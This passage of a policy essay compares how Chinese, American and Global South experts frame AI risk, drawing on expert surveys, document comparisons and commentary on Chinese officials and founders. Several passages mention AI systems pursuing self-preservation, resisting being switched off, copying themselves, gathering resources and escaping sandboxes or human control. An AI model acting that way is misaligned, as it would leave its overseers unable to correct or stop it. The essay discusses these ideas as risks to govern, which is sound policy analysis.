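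The two countries would still control AI differently. Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA reports that China has not proposed this and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. An American camp would normally expect someone independent of both the company and the state to do the checking, such as an auditor, a campaign group or a newspaper. The Chinese system has much less room for independent checks of this kind.

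### Tools and agents

A simpler division than four camps and six questions might fit debates elsewhere better. Field (2025) looked for one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Respondents rated nine statements drawn from earlier interviews with researchers, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field then looked at which answers tended to occur together.

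Beliefs formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and they tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch a system off. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and they tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

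Experts who held the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. Of those who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

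The camps are clusters of beliefs more than groups of people. Field linked two statements when their correlation reached 0.25, a fairly modest level. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

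Field does not report where the respondents lived, so the survey cannot show how Chinese experts divide. The two labels can still be applied to individual Chinese experts. Yao and Zeng Yi clearly see AI as a potential agent. Gong Ke, who says that AI is a system engineers build, is closer to the tool view. Gao treats most AI as a tool and would limit only AI that starts to act like an agent.

The labels fit the state less well. The framework describes a power-seeking agent but recommends kill switches, as one would for a tool. The labels also fit the company founders poorly. Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie expect AI to develop its own successors and are hurrying toward that, whereas the people in Field's sample who wanted to move quickly tended to see AI as a tool. The heads of the American laboratories would not fit this pattern either. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, so the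 survey probably included few people who both fear AI and are building it.

Outside China, the distinction between tools and agents leaves out most of what people are arguing about. Abungu and colleagues' worries about jobs and dictatorship, like the fear of "digital domination" raised in New Delhi, are about which people control AI. The distinction is a useful, clearer way to ask whether AI can escape human control, but it can't replace the questions of who governs AI and who benefits from it.

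Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments. The framework describes a system that gathers resources and copies itself, a textbook case of instrumental convergence, so its drafters evidently know the reasoning, yet their government still opposes slowing down. Learning the arguments may change what people fear without changing what they think should be done about it.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

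A second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compares texts instead of people. The researchers read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages. These included laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. The researchers labeled 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

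| Overlap | Risks | Examples of remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts, companies and officials together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration |
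| Weak | Privacy | Liability; limits on computing power and data |

The strongest agreement concerns risks that no camp claims as its own, such as unreliable software. The risks that divide the American camps fall under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement is graded moderate overall but varies widely between risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but American documents discussed autonomy, self-copying and evasion of human control far more than Chinese ones did. Chinese documents contained little about AI's power to persuade, although Chinese rules have long covered algorithms that can mobilise the public.

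People who agree that a risk exists may also have different ideas of what it is. CAICT tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with how much an AI system adds to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offers. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass CAICT's kind of test and still greatly help a chemist who asks cleverer questions.

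The American documents favour outside audits because an independent tester may find what a company misses. Alibaba's white paper suggests a neutral third party for companies that can't do the testing themselves. The American and Chinese governments could both sign a statement supporting external testing and mean quite different things by it.

The study is already dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, five months before the first edition of China's safety framework, and much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded. The study also left out think-tank reports and international declarations, where Chinese writers often discuss loss of control. Repeating it today would probably find more about loss of control in Chinese documents and less official concern in American ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

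The researchers were also looking for promising subjects for talks, and Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues. That gave them a reason to notice agreement. However, their suggestion that the two governments discuss keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists has held up well. The US treasury secretary raised that subject when official talks resumed in 2026.

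### Shared beliefs with different priorities

Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ in how they frame and rank them. If he is right, the US and British camps fit the Chinese debate poorly because each camp combines beliefs about the risks with priorities among them. A Chinese official could share most of MIRI's views about AI and still spend next year's budget on preventing fraud and cyberattacks.

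The comparison of documents gives Tse some support, since only one of the eight risks, privacy, came out as weak. The scientists' joint statements give him more, because Yao, who lives in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio have signed the same texts on loss of control.

Outside that circle, the disagreement looks more like one about beliefs. CAICT's analysts ranked loss of control fairly low because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Chan argues that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their concerns. He points out that if Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is far off, it makes little sense to ask them to slow down.

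American arguments about extinction are also mostly about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, an American interview show, and sorted each guest's premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

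The guests are a narrow group, and all spoke English to the same host. But if the argument between China and America resembles the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy, evidence about the speed of AI progress might settle it, while talks about priorities will not.

One could test Tse's view against Chan's by asking Chinese and American researchers how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2035 and how they would divide a safety budget. Tse should expect the two groups to give similar probabilities but divide the budget differently, while Chan should expect their probabilities to differ and their budgets to follow from those probabilities.

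### Camps that cannot organise

Another possibility is that China has the same camps but they cannot become visible. An American who fears extinction can join a campaign group, take a grant or work at a research institute, while a graduate in China with the same fear has almost no such options.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this to money and law. China has 539 billionaires, by Forbes' count, and one or two of them could pay for a field of independent safety research. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charity under Communist Party leadership, and the government wants private donors to help deliver services it has approved, such as schools and clinics, without setting their own agenda. Researchers are left with the state, a few university posts and companies that sell safety testing. The article's author met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on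 AI safety full-time, which can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London but is "more of a hobby" in China.

This would explain why Chinese warnings come mostly from academicians and professors, who have secure posts, and why Zeng Yi has allies but no movement. Censorship adds to the difficulty. In September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post about two possible futures, one of them communism, and cut his description of communism short because he doubted it would get past the censors.

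But this explanation applies only to China. Indians, Brazilians and Kenyans can organise, and do so publicly on many subjects, yet the four camps do not dominate their debates about AI either. A lack of funding is probably part of the reason, since Abungu's ILINA Program is one of a small number of African groups working on extreme risk. But well-funded ministries in Delhi and Brasília also start from questions of access and sovereignty, which a lack of funding cannot explain.

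If Chinese researchers are divided into the same camps as US and British ones but don't say so publicly, an anonymous survey using Field's nine statements should sort them into much the same clusters as his respondents. Chinese researchers who move to California or London should join the local camps in the usual proportions. If Beijing allowed independent funding, organisations like MIRI or DAIR should appear within a few years. If a relaxed law produced only more testing companies, the hidden camps probably never existed.

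### Different dividing lines

The camps may also fit badly because they divide people by whether they fear superintelligence, while debates elsewhere divide along different lines. In China the usual division is between development and security, which officials promise to coordinate. In the UN it is between rich and poor countries.

Liu's blog post divides the debate in yet another way, over who will control AI. He took for granted that AI would become superhuman, and expected it to match him within a year at writing kernels, the low-level code he specialises in. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that the alternative to communism in his post was "Cyberpunk 2077", after a video game set in a city where corporations hold the power. In that future, a few companies would keep the best AI and everyone else would have only weak systems. He especially feared Anthropic winning, which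 he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, and gave this fear as his reason for joining DeepSeek, which publishes its models.

The post spread widely, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, then covered it sympathetically. An American reader would struggle to place Liu in one camp, because he expects superhuman machines, as MIRI does, fears corporate power, as DAIR does, and wants powerful models released to everybody, as many accelerationists do. These views fit together easily for Liu because his concern is who will own the machines.

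Some divisions among Chinese AI scientists are regional or institutional. Logogram treats the splits between Beijing and Shanghai laboratories, and between Peking and Tsinghua universities, as important. Disagreements between scientists may partly reflect which city funds them.

The divide between development and security is familiar in the American debate. Gao's "development is paramount" and Zeng's "better slow than sorry" would both make sense in a Senate hearing. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, also put national strength ahead of a pause when he said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. The divide between rich and poor countries is less familiar, because none of the four camps starts by asking who has a computer.

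If people elsewhere divide along other lines, their employer or their country's income should predict their other answers much better than their view of superintelligence does. Xue Lan's support for red lines without a slowdown hints at this, as does the gap between ministries and everyone else in the UN consultation. A proper test would score hundreds of speakers on the six questions and see what predicts their answers.

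The three explanations can each be partly true of different people. Tse's fits the scientists he works with. ChinaTalk's account of money and law explains why so few organisations support those scientists. The third, that debates elsewhere divide along different lines, best explains the positions of governments, including those of China and India. Any international agreement would need governments to sign it.

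Some Chinese scholars argue against a single framework for governing AI risk. One, an associate professor at Tsinghua's centre for international security, calls it "neither achievable nor necessary" in the Philippine Daily Inquirer and would let different models of governance compete to show which work in practice. Competition is a sensible way to learn how to label synthetic video or test hospital software. It works much worse for loss of control over AI or an engineered virus, because a failed approach in one country would harm others too.

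### The case that the camps do fit

The best argument for the four camps is that each has recognisable members in China. Zeng's views would fit in at MIRI, whose memo on China quotes him and his colleagues at length. State newspapers that complain about American restraint often sound like Andreessen, except on markets. The state's working assumption that AI is governable is close to the normal-technology view, and Singh and Vale belong with DAIR. The scheme can be useful even if a third of people don't fit neatly into one camp, since many Americans don't either.

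The camps' vocabulary has also spread, particularly in 2025 and 2026. Mint's *AI race* reports that the 2026 edition of the safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control. According to CBS News, Xi spoke of "loss of control" in June 2026, a month before his speech in Shanghai. Qiushi's article followed in November.

Some Western ideas about AI risk reach Chinese readers through commentary and translation. After Bernie Sanders's panel with Xue and Zeng in April 2026, a Chinese commentary on it appeared on several sites. According to AI Frontiers, it stressed Sanders's fears and his idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Volunteers are also translating Western writing on AI safety into Chinese through projects such as Babel Translation.

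Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese and Western debates match. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) gave this warning about the word "safety". The 2026 framework was also published in English and, according to Mint, was clearly aimed at Western readers. Zhipu's founder can discuss recursive self-improvement as readily as I. J. Good's followers in Berkeley, yet conclude that he should do it first. Founders of American companies can do the same, though, and the American camps still exist, so his position alone doesn't show that those camps don't fit China.

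### "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China"

*The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, an essay by Jacques Thibodeau (who posts as jacquesthibs), rejects the simple version of this defence. His follow-up of 21 November 2026 mostly surveys statements by Chinese officials and companies, which support the title's claim. Qiushi's warning did not ask for a slowdown, and laboratory heads treat self-improving AI as a goal. He suspects that their expectation of AGI without superintelligence shapes how they think about risk.

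The last point is probably the most important for anyone planning advocacy on AI risk. Western advocacy has included open letters, research groups funded by philanthropists, and the recruitment of worried people into AI companies. All of these methods start by persuading someone that superintelligence is possible and that nobody knows how to control it. An engineer who expects AI to become a very good digital worker will agree that such a worker needs supervision and continue building it.

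The other parts of the playbook also face obstacles. A letter asking for a pause now sounds like American policy, whatever its author intended. Philanthropists can't easily fund independent groups. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026), a Chinese-American, doubts that Western appeals will work in a culture where people are more cynical about others' motives and care more about "face". The essay, which alkjash describes as intuitions and anecdotes, attributes nationalism to a sense of collective insecurity shaped by what Chinese people call the century of humiliation. Someone who learned that history at school may well hear "please stop building" as a repeat of old foreign demands. But alkjash left China at age four and cautions that the younger generation partly rejects these attitudes.

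Thibodeau's case has limits. Zeng and Huang signed the 2023 letters, so part of the playbook has already transferred to some people, and Tang Jie is an exception to the claim about superintelligence. Thibodeau accepts that opinion could shift quickly, but Field's survey suggests that translated essays alone would not be enough. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell and one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and their opinions barely changed.

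Thibodeau's claim is also about persuasion, which is separate from whether the labels are accurate. "Existential-risk proponent" might describe Zeng accurately even if no Western campaign could persuade anyone else to take his position. Conversely, a campaign that talked about agents breaking out of their sandboxes and never mentioned superintelligence might do well in China among people who belong to no camp.

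### Whether the fit improved between 2023 and 2026

On the question of whether AI can escape human control, the camps fit China better in 2026 than in 2023 because more people there now discuss it publicly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. When Britain held the Bletchley summit in 2023, few people in China outside that group discussed the subject in public. By 2026, the president, a Party journal and the founder of a leading Chinese AI company had all raised it.

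The US and British camps fit the Chinese debate over slowing AI development less well in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023 several Chinese experts supported a six-month pause, and the debate was mainly among scientists. By September 2026 the foreign ministry and state newspapers had turned it into a dispute with the United States. The state's position had also become clearer, which makes the poor fit easier to see. It may already have existed in 2023, when nobody had asked the state for its position.

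The American camps have also changed their positions. In 2023 the heads of the large AI laboratories signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI but kept racing to develop it. By late 2026 Amodei and Altman had slowed some of their own work, while the US president called efforts to constrain AI a conspiracy. Any comparison of Beijing's position with "the Western view" therefore has to specify which Western view is meant.

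Positions in the Global South have changed less. Governments signed the Bletchley warning in 2023, but by 2026 they were mostly asking for capacity, as they had been before. The clearest change is among scholars. Abungu and colleagues have made a case for poor countries to care about extreme risk that draws on two camps but fits neither. President Ramaphosa's proposal that BRICS set up independent scientific evaluation of AI could be useful both to governments that worry about extinction and to those that only want to know whether a product works.
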